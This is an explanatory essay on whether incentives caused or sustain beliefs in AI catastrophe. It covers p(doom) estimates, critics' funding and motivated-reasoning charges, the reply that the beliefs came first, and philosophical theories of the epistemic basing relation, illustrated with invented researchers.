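# Did incentives create AI catastrophe beliefs, or do they keep them in place? Origin and maintenance in the charge of motivated reasoning

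## The charge that AI risk researchers believe what pays, and the reply that the belief came first

Some people who build or study artificial intelligence (AI) think it could kill everyone or leave humanity permanently unable to control the machines it has made. They include academics, heads of AI companies, staff at small nonprofits and a few full-time activists. Critics say these people believe this because the warnings bring them salaries, grants, company shares, press attention and the admiration of friends, and people tend to believe what benefits them. Those who give the warnings reply that they believed this years before anyone offered them money for it, and both sides could be right.

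### Catastrophe estimates

Much of the argument is about catastrophe estimates, the probabilities that people give to AI causing human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. People in the field call such an estimate "p(doom)", short for the probability of doom. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) lists several, from the week in September when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned with a public warning that drew over 110 million views. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel-winning computer scientist, has put the chance of extinction at 10% to 20%, and Elon Musk has put it as high as 20%. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, gave more than 10% to extinction within the next decade. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave 25% to things going "really, really badly".

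These estimates are of different things. Hubinger's has a ten-year limit, and an outcome can be really, really bad and still leave most people alive. No one calculates these probabilities the way an insurer calculates the chance of a house fire, because there are no past superintelligences to count. According to Axios, 10% can be shorthand inside a lab for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent. That matters for the critics' charge, because very little stops someone from leaning towards 20% rather than 5%, which leaves room for things other than evidence to influence the number.

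### Motivated reasoning, and the charges that critics mix with it

Motivated reasoning means reaching or keeping a conclusion partly because one has something to gain from it, usually without noticing. That incentive can be pay, a grant or shares, but it can also be status, friends or a sense of purpose.

Suppose a researcher lives on grants for studying how AI might escape human control. She reads about an experiment in which a model behaved dangerously, and finds it convincing in ten minutes. Then she reads about one in which the model behaved well, and spends the afternoon looking for the flaw. She finds it, because most experiments have one. At no point has she said anything that she doesn't believe, and yet after some years of this her estimate is higher than the evidence alone would have made it. (An engineer with shares in an AI company can do exactly the same in the other direction.)

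Motivated reasoning differs from lying because the researcher believes what she says. Her diary would match her public statements, whereas a liar's could expose him. Proof of her sincerity would therefore clear her of lying, but not of motivated reasoning.

Critics often shift from accusing people of self-deception to accusing them of dishonesty. Weiss-Blatt (2026), in *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance*, reviewed a documentary about AI and twice quoted the newsletter writer David William Silva with approval. In one passage, Silva describes people who "have stopped noticing they have no evidence" for their predictions. In the other, he writes that the people behind the alarm know they lack the evidence and carry on because the audience is profitable. Nobody can both know they lack evidence and fail to notice it, so if both passages describe the same people, at least one is wrong.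 The two accusations also require quite different proof.

Other charges are about what the warnings achieve for AI companies. One is that the warnings are marketing, because they imply that a product powerful enough to end the world must be good enough to run a business. Many people read Hubinger's statement this way because it came weeks before a stock market listing that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. Investors seem unworried by the risk. Axios' *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (2026) cites an analyst at the ratings firm S&P who says the end of civilisation doesn't come up in meetings. It adds that the risk if anything helps the companies, because businesses and governments will have to buy AI to defend themselves against AI. But AI stocks fell during the same wave of warnings, and even a warning that helped sales may not have been made for that purpose.

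Another charge is that large firms want rules they can meet and their rivals can't, which economists call regulatory capture. Ahmed (2026), in *Behind the AI ‘Extinction’ Power Bid*, accuses AI firms of invoking unproven extinction warnings to justify restrictions on smaller competitors. AlgorithmWatch, in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, likens the industry to tobacco companies, but thinks it more likely that executives saw the story worked and pushed it than that they secretly agreed to do so. Lennard (2026) makes a further charge, of distraction, in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, arguing that talk of extinction lets the companies avoid addressing the harms they already cause, whatever their executives believe.

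Lennard's qualification helps show how much these charges differ from a charge of motivated reasoning. An executive could be right about the danger, for excellent reasons, and still find it useful against a competitor. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* comes closer to charging motivated reasoning. It is a sceptical post on a discussion forum for effective altruism (a movement that urges donors to use data and reason to do the most good). The post accepts that the experts are sincere and asks what else could have led so many intelligent people to an unreasonable view. That question depends on the post's earlier argument that the view is unreasonable because humans have never gone extinct.

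### Andreessen, Sacks and Weiss-Blatt

Marc Andreessen, who co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, made what is probably the best-known version of the charge in a 2023 essay on the firm's website. He borrowed an economists' story about Prohibition in the United States, in which Baptists wanted alcohol banned because they thought drinking was wicked, and bootleggers wanted it banned because they sold it illegally. Andreessen thinks AI has attracted both kinds of people. He writes that anyone who receives a salary or grant "to foster AI panic" is probably a bootlegger, and says that universities, think tanks, activist groups and media outlets pay them. He describes a whole profession of AI safety experts and risk researchers who are "paid to be doomers".

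Money is only part of Andreessen's explanation. He suspects that some of the people who build AI warn about it to boast, and compares them to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, whose guilt over the atomic bomb struck a colleague as a way of claiming credit for it. He also thinks that worry about AI in the San Francisco Bay Area has become a cult whose members have worked themselves into a frenzy. He accuses the "bootleggers," who warn about AI for profit, of bad faith, but cult members believe what they say. If they have fooled themselves because the group gives them friends and purpose, that is motivated reasoning even without a financial incentive.

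Andreessen also writes that impugning people's motives isn't enough, and that critics have to judge the arguments on their merits. He thinks the arguments fail because a machine is not alive and has no goals. He has a large stake of his own. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, report that his firm was among the backers who launched a political fund with more than $100 million to oppose AI regulation.

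David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI, brought the charge into government in November 2025. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) describes a post on X in which Sacks blamed American distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" funded by a few rich donors. As evidence that "propaganda money" had worked, he cited polling in which 83% of people in China and 39% in the United States thought that AI's benefits outweigh its harms.

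Sacks's charge is about the public. He claims that money bought a campaign and the campaign changed minds, which could be true without explaining why a researcher at a nonprofit holds her views. The polling is weak evidence even for his claim, since China and the United States differ in many ways besides their philanthropists. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, raised another objection, telling Roytburg that most people who worry about AI worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which are not what the donors talk about. Sacks himself has close ties to the venture capital industry, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the former adviser has since launched his own political fund for AI.

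Sacks drew on the work of Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who reviewed the film. Her stake is smaller: she has a book on the backlash against technology companies and a newsletter, "AI Panic", that depends on there being a panic to cover. She has spent years mapping the groups that work on extinction risk from AI and their donors, and critics usually cite her funding totals. The Techdirt article *2023* put the total at half a billion dollars since 2014. By November 2025 her figure was more than $1 billion, and in her October 2026 map it was nearly $3 billion.

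The newest total combines past grants with projections and with transfers between organisations, which can lead to the same dollar being counted twice, so it does not measure how much money researchers have received. Still, the order of magnitude looks about right. The largest donor on her map is Coefficient Giving (until recently Open Philanthropy), the philanthropy of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million to AI safety and security work in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and is on track for over $1 billion in 2026. That would bring its three-year total to about $1.5 billion.

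A New York Post article reposted on bubbles.town cites larger figures from a report by a group called the Bull Moose Project. According to the report, the same network of donors has spent $5.9 billion, with another $37.8 billion pledged. The report is a poor guide to what any researcher stands to gain, because it seems to cover much more than the pay of people who study AI risk. For example, it counts more than $611 million in donations to political candidates and advocacy groups.

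The funding totals show that an incentive exists and is growing fast. Coefficient Giving expects to commit about twice as much in 2026 as Weiss-Blatt found for the whole period from 2014 to 2023. But the totals can't show that the incentive has changed anyone's mind. Weiss-Blatt points out that Stop AI, a protest group whose slogans express as much alarm as any other group's, runs on volunteers and has no such funding, so people evidently come to this belief without a salary.

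It is unclear whether the money encourages or discourages alarm about AI. Moskovitz and another leading donor, the early Skype employee Jaan Tallinn, were early investors in Anthropic. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that the head of Coefficient Giving expects new AI fortunes to add some $40 billion a year to American philanthropy of all kinds if Anthropic and its main rival, OpenAI, go public. A nonprofit hoping for some of that money has reason both to sound alarmed about AI companies and to hope they prosper.

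Defenders of AI safety have started to make the same charge against their critics. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, collected over 10,000 posts from the weeks around Coxon's resignation and traced much of the "follow the money" talk to accounts with ties to the AI industry, its political funds and the White House, although some of the busiest critics had no known ties. Johnston, whose sympathies are with the safety side, concedes that its groups are also well funded and deserve scepticism. The accusers' interests are worth knowing, but they do little to settle whether the accusation is true, because people with a financial interest in a claim can still be right, whether they are AI investors or grant-funded researchers.

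### The priority reply

The blogger Scott Alexander gives the fullest recent statement of the reply in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). He calls all the stories about hype, distraction and regulatory capture clearly false, and he gives three reasons. Experts outside the big companies are just as worried as those inside. Such a plot would be an incredibly dumb business plan. And the company leaders who now give the warnings gave the same ones before they had companies, in many cases before they worked in the industry or the industry existed.

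The last of these, the priority reply, is that the belief can't be due to the money because it came first. Alexander's main example is Amodei, who was discussing the danger of superintelligence with other worried people in 2013, when neither Anthropic nor OpenAI existed and he had no job in technology.

The reply that the belief came first is a very strong argument against a corporate plot. A marketing campaign needs a product, and a man who gave a warning in 2013 did not invent it for a share sale in 2026. The reply is also good evidence against lying, since people seldom keep up a lie for years when it earns them nothing. It does little to answer Lennard, who never claimed the executives were insincere.

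Alexander's defense also doesn't cover most of the groups Andreessen and Weiss-Blatt accuse, because he is defending companies and they are mainly accusing nonprofits, universities and think tanks. His point about outside experts partly fills this gap. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation, few of whom presumably depend on safety grants. Over half gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or some similarly permanent and severe loss of human power.

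His other examples support him less clearly. Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 and founded a nonprofit to work on AI safety. Daniel Kokotajlo left in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. He then started a nonprofit that warns about AI. His willingness to risk that much money is excellent evidence of sincerity. But a critic of the nonprofits will point out that both men moved into work with its own incentives, which offers less money and perhaps more esteem. People disagree about how much nonprofit pay could sway anyone's beliefs, and the sharpest dispute is about pay at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest of these nonprofits.

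Even if every critic agreed about the dates, a more basic difficulty would remain, because knowing when someone adopted a belief doesn't show why they still hold it. Imagine a woman who became convinced of the danger in 2008, when she had no job in the field and her friends thought the idea was silly. By 2026 she runs an institute with thirty staff, her reputation rests on the danger being real, and nearly everyone she eats dinner with agrees that it is. Money played no part in how she came to her view, but her early conviction is equally consistent with several explanations of why she still holds it. She may go back over the arguments every year and still find them persuasive. She may have stopped looking hard at the other side because she would now lose too much by changing her mind. Or, without these incentives, she might still be worried but put the risk at 5% rather than 30%.

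The reply that the belief came first answers the claim that incentives created it. But a critic may mean that incentives now sustain the belief or raise people's estimates of the risk, and Andreessen's complaint about people who are "paid to be doomers" reads at least as naturally that way. A researcher who joined a funded institute in 2022 and formed her views there can't make this reply on her own behalf.

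## What starts a belief, what keeps it in place, and which reasons it rests on

A critic who says that people believe in AI catastrophe because the belief benefits them could be making any of three claims. Each is about what a particular person would believe without the incentive, and one can be true of that person while the others are false.

### The origin, maintenance and inflation claims

The origin claim is that an incentive caused a person to form the belief. The test is whether she would have formed it without the incentive. The maintenance claim is that an incentive now keeps the belief in place, whatever started it. The test is whether she would drop the belief if the incentive went away. The inflation claim is that an incentive raises her estimate of the risk. Without the incentive, her estimate should fall, but she would still believe there is some risk.

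Nobody can run these tests on a real person, because that would require observing how her life would have gone without the salary. But the tests help clarify what a critic is claiming, and therefore what kind of evidence would count for or against the claim.

The answers depend on which incentive the critic has in mind. Someone who earned nothing from the subject in 2008 may still have had friends who admired her for worrying about it, so their admiration could have started her belief even if money didn't. The answers also depend on what counts as the belief. Hardly anyone puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at zero, so if the belief were only that one is possible, hardly anyone would ever drop it. In the examples below, a person holds the belief if she gives catastrophe a chance of at least 10%. That threshold is arbitrary, but without one, someone whose estimate fell from 40% to 3% would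 count as having only adjusted her belief, when most people would say she had changed her mind.

An incentive can start a belief and then stop mattering, or it can come to sustain a belief that began for other reasons. The four people in this table are invented.

| What happened | Did an incentive start the belief? | Does an incentive keep it in place? |
|---|---|---|
| A graduate joins a safety institute for the pay and picks up her colleagues' view. She would lose it within a year of leaving. | Yes | Yes |
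| A graduate joins for the pay and picks up the same view. She then works through the arguments, and would keep the view if she left. | Yes | No |
| A student reads the arguments in 2008, unpaid, and they convince her. By 2026 they no longer do, but she runs an institute and can't bring herself to give up the view. | No | Yes |
| A student reads the arguments in 2008, unpaid, and they convince her. By 2026 she runs an institute, and would keep the view if it closed. | No | No |

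We can't tell the two students apart by dates. Similarly, a critic can't tell the graduates apart by proving that their beliefs began with a pay cheque, even though one of them now believes what she does because of the arguments.

The example of Nora, another invented researcher, puts numbers on the inflation claim. In 2008 she is a student with no job in the field. She reads the arguments and estimates the chance of catastrophe at 20%. In 2017 an AI safety institute hires her, and in 2026 she reports 40%.

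Her salary can't have started her belief, because she already held it nine years before the institute hired her. But that is only true of her original estimate of 20%. Her estimate rose by another 20 percentage points after she was hired, so she can't say that the increase came before the salary.

Whether the job contributed to the increase depends on the number she would give in 2026 without it. (Losing the job and never having had it turn out to differ, but they can be treated as the same for now.) If she would still say 40%, the job made no difference, and the enormous improvement in AI systems over those nine years could account for the whole increase. If she would say 25%, the inflation claim is true, and the job has added 15 points. If she would say 3%, the maintenance claim is true, because without the job she would no longer hold the belief. She might even say 60%, if the institute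 rewards people for sounding moderate in front of politicians, and then the incentive is lowering her estimate.

The increase from 20% to 40% could come entirely from evidence, so it doesn't measure how much the job inflated her estimate. Even if her estimate had stayed at 20%, the job could have inflated it, because without the job it might have fallen to 12%.

### Having a good reason and believing for that reason

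Suppose Nora says that she believes in the danger because of the arguments, and that her salary has nothing to do with it. The arguments she gives are good, but that doesn't establish that she believes because of them.

Philosophers use the term "basing relation" for the relation between a belief and a reason for which someone holds it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation*, this relation distinguishes the good reasons that help justify a person's belief from the good reasons she merely has. Ye's *A Doxastic-Causal Theory of Epistemic Basing* gives the example of two students, Anna and Barry, who have both done exceptionally well in their papers and exams and both believe they will get an A. Anna believes it because of her results, and Barry believes it because he hopes it is true. Barry has just as much evidence as Anna, but his belief isn't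 based on it.

Schönherr (2022), in *Doxastic justification through dispositions to cause*, takes a starker example from the philosopher John Turri. A juror has paid close attention throughout a trial and has excellent evidence that the defendant is guilty, but she disregards it all and believes he is guilty because a coin came up heads. Korcz (1997), in *Recent Work On The Basing Relation*, would call her belief justifiable but not justified, because she has the evidence to justify it but hasn't based it on that evidence.

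Critics think AI researchers are in a position similar to Barry's. A critic can accept that the arguments for AI risk are good and that Nora knows them by heart, and still say that she believes their conclusion because her job depends on it. Winning the debate about the arguments would therefore not answer the charge against Nora, but it would make the charge matter much less, since the public has more interest in whether AI is dangerous than in why Nora believes it is.

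Asking Nora what her belief rests on doesn't settle the question either. The philosopher Keith Lehrer once proposed that a belief rests on whatever evidence the person would use to justify it. Jewell (2015), in *Believing for Reasons*, objects that the person might be disposed to lie. An honest person can also be wrong. Korcz imagines a man called Wiley who has read so many books and watched so many films about roadrunners that his head is full of images of them. Driving through the desert, he sees a blur cross the road and correctly concludes, from what he has read, that it was a roadrunner. When someone asks how he knows, he sincerely but wrongly says that he saw it clearly. Nora could also be mistaken about her own reasons.

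### How reasons can change while the belief stays

Jewell rejects the view that a person's reasons for a belief are simply whatever reasoning first led her to it, and attributes a view of this kind to the philosopher Gilbert Harman. If it were right, Nora's reasons would be the arguments she read in 2008, and the reply that the belief came first would answer the maintenance claim as well as the origin claim. Jewell argues against it with a story about a flatmate.

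Margie finds a new flatmate, Ai, and learns that she was born in the year of the Ox. Margie believes in astrology, so she concludes that Ai is easy-going. Later she finds out that Ai grew up in Santa Cruz, and takes that as a further reason to think so. Then she loses her faith in astrology. She still believes that Ai was born in the year of the Ox and that Ai is easy-going, but she no longer believes the one because of the other. (Growing up in Santa Cruz may not be much of a reason either, but it beats the zodiac.)

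If Margie's reasons were whatever first produced her belief, she could never have added Santa Cruz as a reason, because she already held the belief when she heard about it. She could never have dropped astrology as a reason either, because she can't change the fact that it first produced the belief. People do add and discard reasons, so Jewell concludes that a belief's reasons can't be a matter of its history. Harman accepted that someone's reasons can change after she forms a belief, but Jewell finds little in his theory to explain how.

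Margie's belief began for a bad reason and came to rest on a better one, as did that of the graduate who joined an institute for the pay and then worked through the arguments. A belief can also start from a good reason and end up resting on a bad one. Someone might judge her flatmate easy-going after living with her for a month, then stop trusting her own judgement of people, take up astrology, and go on believing the same thing because of the flatmate's star sign. Nobody else would notice the change, because what she says about the flatmate stays the same.

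A belief's bad origin may still give some reason to doubt it, but when a belief's history counts against it is a separate question. The claim that incentives maintain the belief depends on what keeps it in place now.

### Causes that sustain a belief

The philosopher Paul Moser has one of the simplest theories of this kind. He holds that a person's belief rests on a reason if it is sustained by her accepting the reason and associating it with the belief. She associates the two if she has at some point been aware that the reason supports the belief, and would therefore turn to that reason if she thought about her evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a sustaining reason to a rope that holds a hanging plant in position. Whether the rope is holding the plant now doesn't depend on who hung it or what they used at the time.

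Moser adds that the reason must sustain the belief in a normal way, because a cause can produce a belief in an odd way. The philosopher Alvin Plantinga imagines being so rattled by suddenly seeing a woman called Sylvia that he drops his tea, scalds his leg and comes to believe that his leg hurts. Seeing Sylvia helped to cause that belief, but it isn't his reason for holding it. There is no agreed account of which ways are normal.

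Moser may also require too much awareness. Korcz points out that someone who learns from an astronomy textbook that the sun has spots relies on the textbook being reliable, though she may never have thought about whether it is. Nora likewise relies on the competence of colleagues whose results she hasn't checked.

The comparison with a rope helps with the charge about incentives because a sustaining cause doesn't have to be a reason. Nora needs oxygen to keep believing in AI risk, but oxygen isn't part of her case for it. A salary could likewise help keep her belief in place without her considering it evidence.

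### The superstitious lawyer

Lehrer devised a counterexample to theories like Moser's. A lawyer defends a man who, the evidence shows, committed seven murders, and everyone assumes he also committed an eighth. The lawyer has absolute faith in tarot cards, and a reading persuades him that his client is innocent of the eighth. He goes back over the evidence and finds a long, complicated proof that the client is innocent of that murder, and he recognizes that it is a proof. But the murders were so grisly, and he wants so badly to believe that the killer of all eight victims has been caught, that only his faith in the cards, and not the proof, could convince him.

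Lehrer thinks that the lawyer knows his client is innocent, and knows it because of the proof. If Lehrer is right, a belief can rest on a reason that neither produced it nor sustains it, and Moser is wrong. But another philosopher, Alvin Goldman, thinks that if the lawyer believes solely because of the cards, he doesn't know that his client is innocent and isn't even justified in believing it.

Schönherr calls the result gridlock. Philosophers who side with Lehrer have to explain away the lawyer's luck, since the cards could easily have come out differently, and those who side with Goldman see no reason to try. Korcz replies that the luck isn't essential to the example, because we could suppose that the cards are completely reliable and the lawyer knows it. That seems to make the example fairer but also weaker, since the cards would then give the lawyer a perfectly good reason for the belief,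 and the lawyer would hardly need the proof.

Nora could be in the lawyer's position. Suppose she now finds the prospect of human extinction so unbearable that no argument alone could make her accept a 40% chance of it, and she accepts it only because everyone at the institute does. She can recite a sound argument for 40% and recognises that it is sound. Lehrer's supporters would say that her belief rests on the argument. Goldman's answer seems better for someone deciding whether to rely on her estimate, because if the institute's view had been 5%, she would have said 5% with the same argument in front of her.

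### Reasons that would have caused the belief

Marshall Swain agreed with Lehrer about the lawyer but tried to keep a link between reasons and causes. On Swain's theory, a belief rests on a reason if the reason causes it, or if the reason would have been a cause of it had its actual causes been absent. The second condition assumes that the person would still have both the belief and the reason, and that as little else about her as possible would be different.

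In the lawyer's case, we imagine that the cards are gone but he is still convinced that his client is innocent. His desire to believe the client guilty must then be gone too, because without the cards it would have stopped him from being convinced. Without that desire, nothing prevents the proof from persuading him, so Swain can say that the belief rests on the proof. This is different from asking what would have happened if the lawyer had simply never consulted the cards. In that case, he would have gone on thinking his client guilty.

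According to Schönherr, Turri objects that a reason that would have caused a belief had things been different does nothing to explain why the person believes it. Turri uses an example from baseball. Curt Schilling pitches brilliantly in a deciding game and the Boston Red Sox win, while Pedro Martinez sits in the clubhouse throughout. If Schilling hadn't pitched, Martinez would have, and the Red Sox would still have won, but nobody would say that Martinez helped to win the game.

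In other counterexamples, Swain's theory counts the wrong things as reasons. In Joseph Tolliver's, a student measures the length of a pendulum and uses it to calculate how long each swing takes, so her belief about the swing rests on her belief about the length. But if she had somehow had both beliefs without the measurement, her belief about the swing would have supported her belief about the length, so Swain's theory wrongly makes the first a reason for the second. In Korcz's version of the lawyer's case, the card reading also makes the lawyer reject the proof. Without the cards, she would not have doubted the proof and it would have persuaded her, so the theory implies that her belief rests on a proof she has rejected.

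Turri's objection seems right about explanation. If Nora's salary keeps her belief in place and the arguments are only a fallback, then the arguments don't explain why she believes. But they do affect how worried anyone should be about her salary. Schönherr argues that a reason that would sustain a belief if needed can justify it as well as one that already sustains it. If good arguments would sustain Nora's belief as soon as her salary stopped mattering to her, then her belief is under the control of those arguments even while her salary sustains it.

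### Switching causes off one at a time

Kevin McCain's theory uses an everyday idea about causes, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes: if one thing causes another, then changing the cause in the right way should be a way of changing its effect. McCain says that a belief rests on a set of reasons at a given time if it meets three conditions at that time:

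- Each reason is a direct cause of the belief, so that changing the reason could change the belief even with everything else held fixed.
- Each reason is an actual cause, one that is really making a difference (allowing for other causes that could do the same work).
- If someone switched off every other direct cause and left the reasons as they are, the person would still have the belief.

McCain's account can handle Plantinga's case of the scalded leg, because seeing Sylvia affects the belief only through the tea and the pain. It can also handle the case of the lawyer, at least for anyone who agrees with Goldman. If the cards lost their influence and the proof remained, the lawyer would stop believing that his client is innocent, so his belief doesn't rest on the proof.

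Requiring a belief's reasons to be its direct causes creates problems. If someone draws one conclusion and uses it to reach another, McCain has to say that her final belief doesn't rest on her original premises, although it depends on them. Flowerree, in *Infection and Directness in the Interventionist Account of the Basing Relation*, argues that evidence may never be a direct cause, because it first has to make the conclusion seem true to the person. As long as the conclusion still seems true to her and she is still disposed to believe what seems true, changing the evidence makes no difference to her belief. If so, no belief could rest on evidence in McCain's sense.

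These are serious problems for a complete theory of basing. But McCain's third condition is valuable even if the theory fails, because it gives a test for what a defender of Nora would most like to know, which is whether she would still believe if the salary, the friends and the reputation were removed and the arguments remained.

### Taking something to be a reason

Ye thinks that why a reason causes a belief matters much more than the route it takes. On Ye's theory, a belief rests on a reason if the reason causes the belief, and does so because the person believes that the reason supports it. Pressing a computer mouse moves the cursor only because engineers built the computer to do that. In the same way, evidence leads someone to a conclusion only because she already believes that this sort of evidence supports it. Plantinga never thought that seeing Sylvia was evidence about his leg, so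 his belief about his leg doesn't rest on seeing her.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ye's theory allows that a reason might sustain a belief it did not produce. Someone could then acquire a belief first and base it on a reason years later. For example, a graduate who absorbed her colleagues' view over lunch in 2022 could read the arguments carefully in 2024, come to think they support it, and believe it because of them from then on.

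Ye denies that a belief can rest on something the person thinks has nothing to do with its truth. No AI researcher thinks that her pay is evidence that AI is dangerous, so Ye would deny that Nora's belief could rest on her salary. Jewell disagrees, holding that a very superstitious person can believe something for a reason that she herself considers worthless. But even if Jewell is right, critics need only claim that Nora's salary helps to cause her belief, not that it is one of her reasons. So when she says, truthfully, that her salary is not among her reasons, she hasn't denied their claim.

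### Forgotten evidence

Most people believe that tigers are native to Asia but have no idea where they learned it. Goldman used cases like this to argue that a belief can still be justified after the person has forgotten the evidence for it. Moore (2023) retells one of Goldman's examples in *Can the Epistemic Basing Relation be a Brain Process?* A woman called Sally reads in the *New York Times* that broccoli is good for her. Two years later she still believes it, but she can't remember where she got the idea.

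This is awkward for theories based only on what sustains a belief now, because Sally has forgotten the article and it no longer holds up her belief. One response is that her belief still rests on the article because the article produced it, so a belief's origin can matter to what it rests on now. Swain's definition allows for this, since it includes reasons that a person used to have. McCain's counts only causes operating at the time in question, so Sally's belief would have to rest on something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests she could reason that she feels sure about broccoli and that such feelings have usually turned out to be right. Her belief would then rest on her trust in her own memory.

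Forgotten evidence may be quite common among people who have long worried about AI. By 2026 Nora might remember finding the arguments of 2008 convincing but be unable to reconstruct half of them. Her estimate would then rest partly on her confidence that her younger self had thought it through. That isn't motivated reasoning, and it isn't unreasonable, since nobody can rebuild all her opinions from scratch. But it doesn't guarantee that she has taken account of what people have learned since 2008. An incentive could also easily influence her estimate, just by making her a little less keen to check it.

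People often keep a belief because nothing has made them reconsider it. So when critics and defenders argue about whether money or evidence keeps a belief in place, the answer may sometimes be neither.

### When losing the job would change nothing

The test for the maintenance claim was whether Nora would drop the belief if the incentive were removed. If she would stop believing in the danger soon after leaving the institute, and nothing else had changed, then the job was keeping the belief in place. The test works less well if she would go on believing.

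Imagine a table with four legs at the corners and a fifth in the middle. Either the corner legs or the middle leg could hold it up alone, but all five are supporting it. Philosophers call this overdetermination. If two good reasons support a belief in the same way, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts the belief as resting on both.

Suppose that either Nora's arguments or her job alone would be enough to keep her convinced. Her belief would then survive the loss of either one, so its survival wouldn't show that the missing one had no effect. If she left the job and still believed, a defender would be wrong to conclude that the job had never supported her belief. If someone refuted her arguments while she was still at the institute, she would also go on believing, and a critic could make the same mistake by concluding that the arguments had never mattered.

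The test needs a second step to detect an incentive in a case like this. We suppose that the arguments no longer persuade her, and ask whether she would then hold the belief only while she had the job. If so, the job could sustain the belief by itself. But this doesn't show whether the job is sustaining it now or would do so only if the arguments stopped persuading her.

For most purposes this hardly matters. If good arguments alone would keep Nora convinced, a critic who shows that her job also supports her belief has shown very little, because she would believe the same thing without the job. The worrying cases are those where the arguments aren't enough. She might find them suggestive but inconclusive, and need the job as well to reach the 10% line. Removing either the arguments or the job would then end the belief, so the simple test gives the right answer, and attributing her belief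 to the arguments alone would be as misleading as attributing it to the money alone.

Evans (2012) observes in *The problem of the basing relation* that "beliefs stand or fall with their bases", and proposes that a belief rests on a reason if the person is disposed to revise the belief when she loses the reason. This allows for overdetermined beliefs, since someone can be disposed to change her mind but not do it because something else is holding the belief in place. It also means that one observation won't reveal much. If Nora loses an argument for her estimate and the estimate doesn't move, she may have other arguments for it, or she may have a financial incentive to keep it.

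A change in Nora's estimate can also mislead people. Jewell notes that someone who is far too confident of a claim may find new evidence that makes it only 70% likely. That person can then start to believe the claim because of that evidence while becoming less confident of it. So if Nora studied the question afresh and lowered her estimate from 40% to 25%, her belief could now rest on better reasons than ever, though a critic might say that it was weakening because she had finally examined it honestly.

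### Incentives that work through the evidence

An incentive may affect how people judge the arguments for a belief, instead of supporting the belief separately from those arguments. Flowerree says that wanting something to be true usually affects how strongly people think the evidence supports it, rather than directly making them believe it.

In Flowerree's example, an employer called Chet reviews a hundred job applications and decides that a candidate called Trayvon has a poor file. The file really is poor, since Trayvon has little experience and didn't attend a prestigious school. But Chet would have judged the same file differently if the name on it had sounded white. He doesn't know he is biased, and race isn't one of his premises, but it affects what he concludes from them. Because his conclusion about Trayvon is correct and the evidence supports it, someone could find the bias only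 by looking at how he treats other files.

Nora's job could affect her in the same way, if she judges a reassuring experiment more harshly than an alarming one. Her belief would then rest on evidence that she could cite accurately. On Ye's account, something would still be wrong with it, because a belief rests properly on a reason only if the person is justified in thinking that the reason supports it. Ye adapts an example from Turri, in which a detective has strong evidence that John is the murderer and believes it because of that evidence, but thinks the evidence points to John only because he read it in some tea leaves. If an argument looks strong to Nora because of her job, she is in much the same position as the detective, even if the argument is strong.

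An incentive can also affect which papers Nora reads. Suppose that the research on AI risk published between 2017 and 2026 is evenly balanced, and that each paper is sound but minor, so that it multiplies or divides the odds of catastrophe by 1.1. If she read equal numbers of alarming and reassuring papers, she would finish where she started, at 20%. But alarming papers help her more with her next grant application, so she reads 30 of them and only 20 reassuring ones. Her odds began at 1 to 4, and the ten extra alarming papers raise them to about 2.6 to 4, or a probability of 39%. Her estimate almost doubles even though she weighs every paper fairly.

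(If her colleagues simply forward her the alarming papers, and she reads whatever arrives, her estimate goes up by just as much. That would be an effect of the job but not of motivated reasoning, since what she stands to gain has played no part in it.)

Here it matters whether we imagine Nora losing the job or never having had it. If she resigns in 2026, her estimate stays at 39%, because she still remembers the 50 papers. Comparing her estimates before and after she resigns would therefore show no inflation. But if the institute had never hired her, and she had read a balanced selection, her estimate would be 20%. The inflation claim is that her estimate is higher than it would otherwise be, so the right comparison is with the case in which she never took the job. Even if she read a balanced selection from the time she resigned, she would stay at 39%. To get back to 20%, she would have to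 read ten more reassuring papers than alarming ones, or realise how she had chosen the first 50 and allow for it.

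## When the history of a belief counts against it

Suppose a critic could prove that Nora's job raised her estimate from 20% to 39%. That wouldn't make AI any less dangerous, because the danger doesn't depend on why Nora believes in it. But it might show that her estimate isn't justified, or that other people should put less weight on her word. A belief's origin can support one of these conclusions without supporting the others.

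### The genetic fallacy

The genetic fallacy (from "genesis") is judging a claim true or false merely from how people came to believe it. In an example from LibreTexts' *Genetic Fallacy*, a senator gives her reasons for an idea, and a listener says they must be flawed because the idea came to her in a dream. Her reasons may be bad, but getting the idea from a dream doesn't make them bad.

Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, dates the term "genetic fallacy" to the 1920s or 1930s. The philosophers Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel often get credit for it because of their 1934 textbook, *An Introduction to Logic and Scientific Method*. The term originally covered a narrower mistake about science, confusing the history of a theory with its logical structure. In 1938 Hans Reichenbach drew a distinction that helps explain this mistake, between the context of discovery, which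 is how someone comes upon an idea, and the context of justification, which is how she supports it. According to Ward (2010), in *The Value of Genetic Fallacies*, philosophers have widely accepted the distinction since then and have traditionally treated confusing the two contexts as a genetic fallacy.

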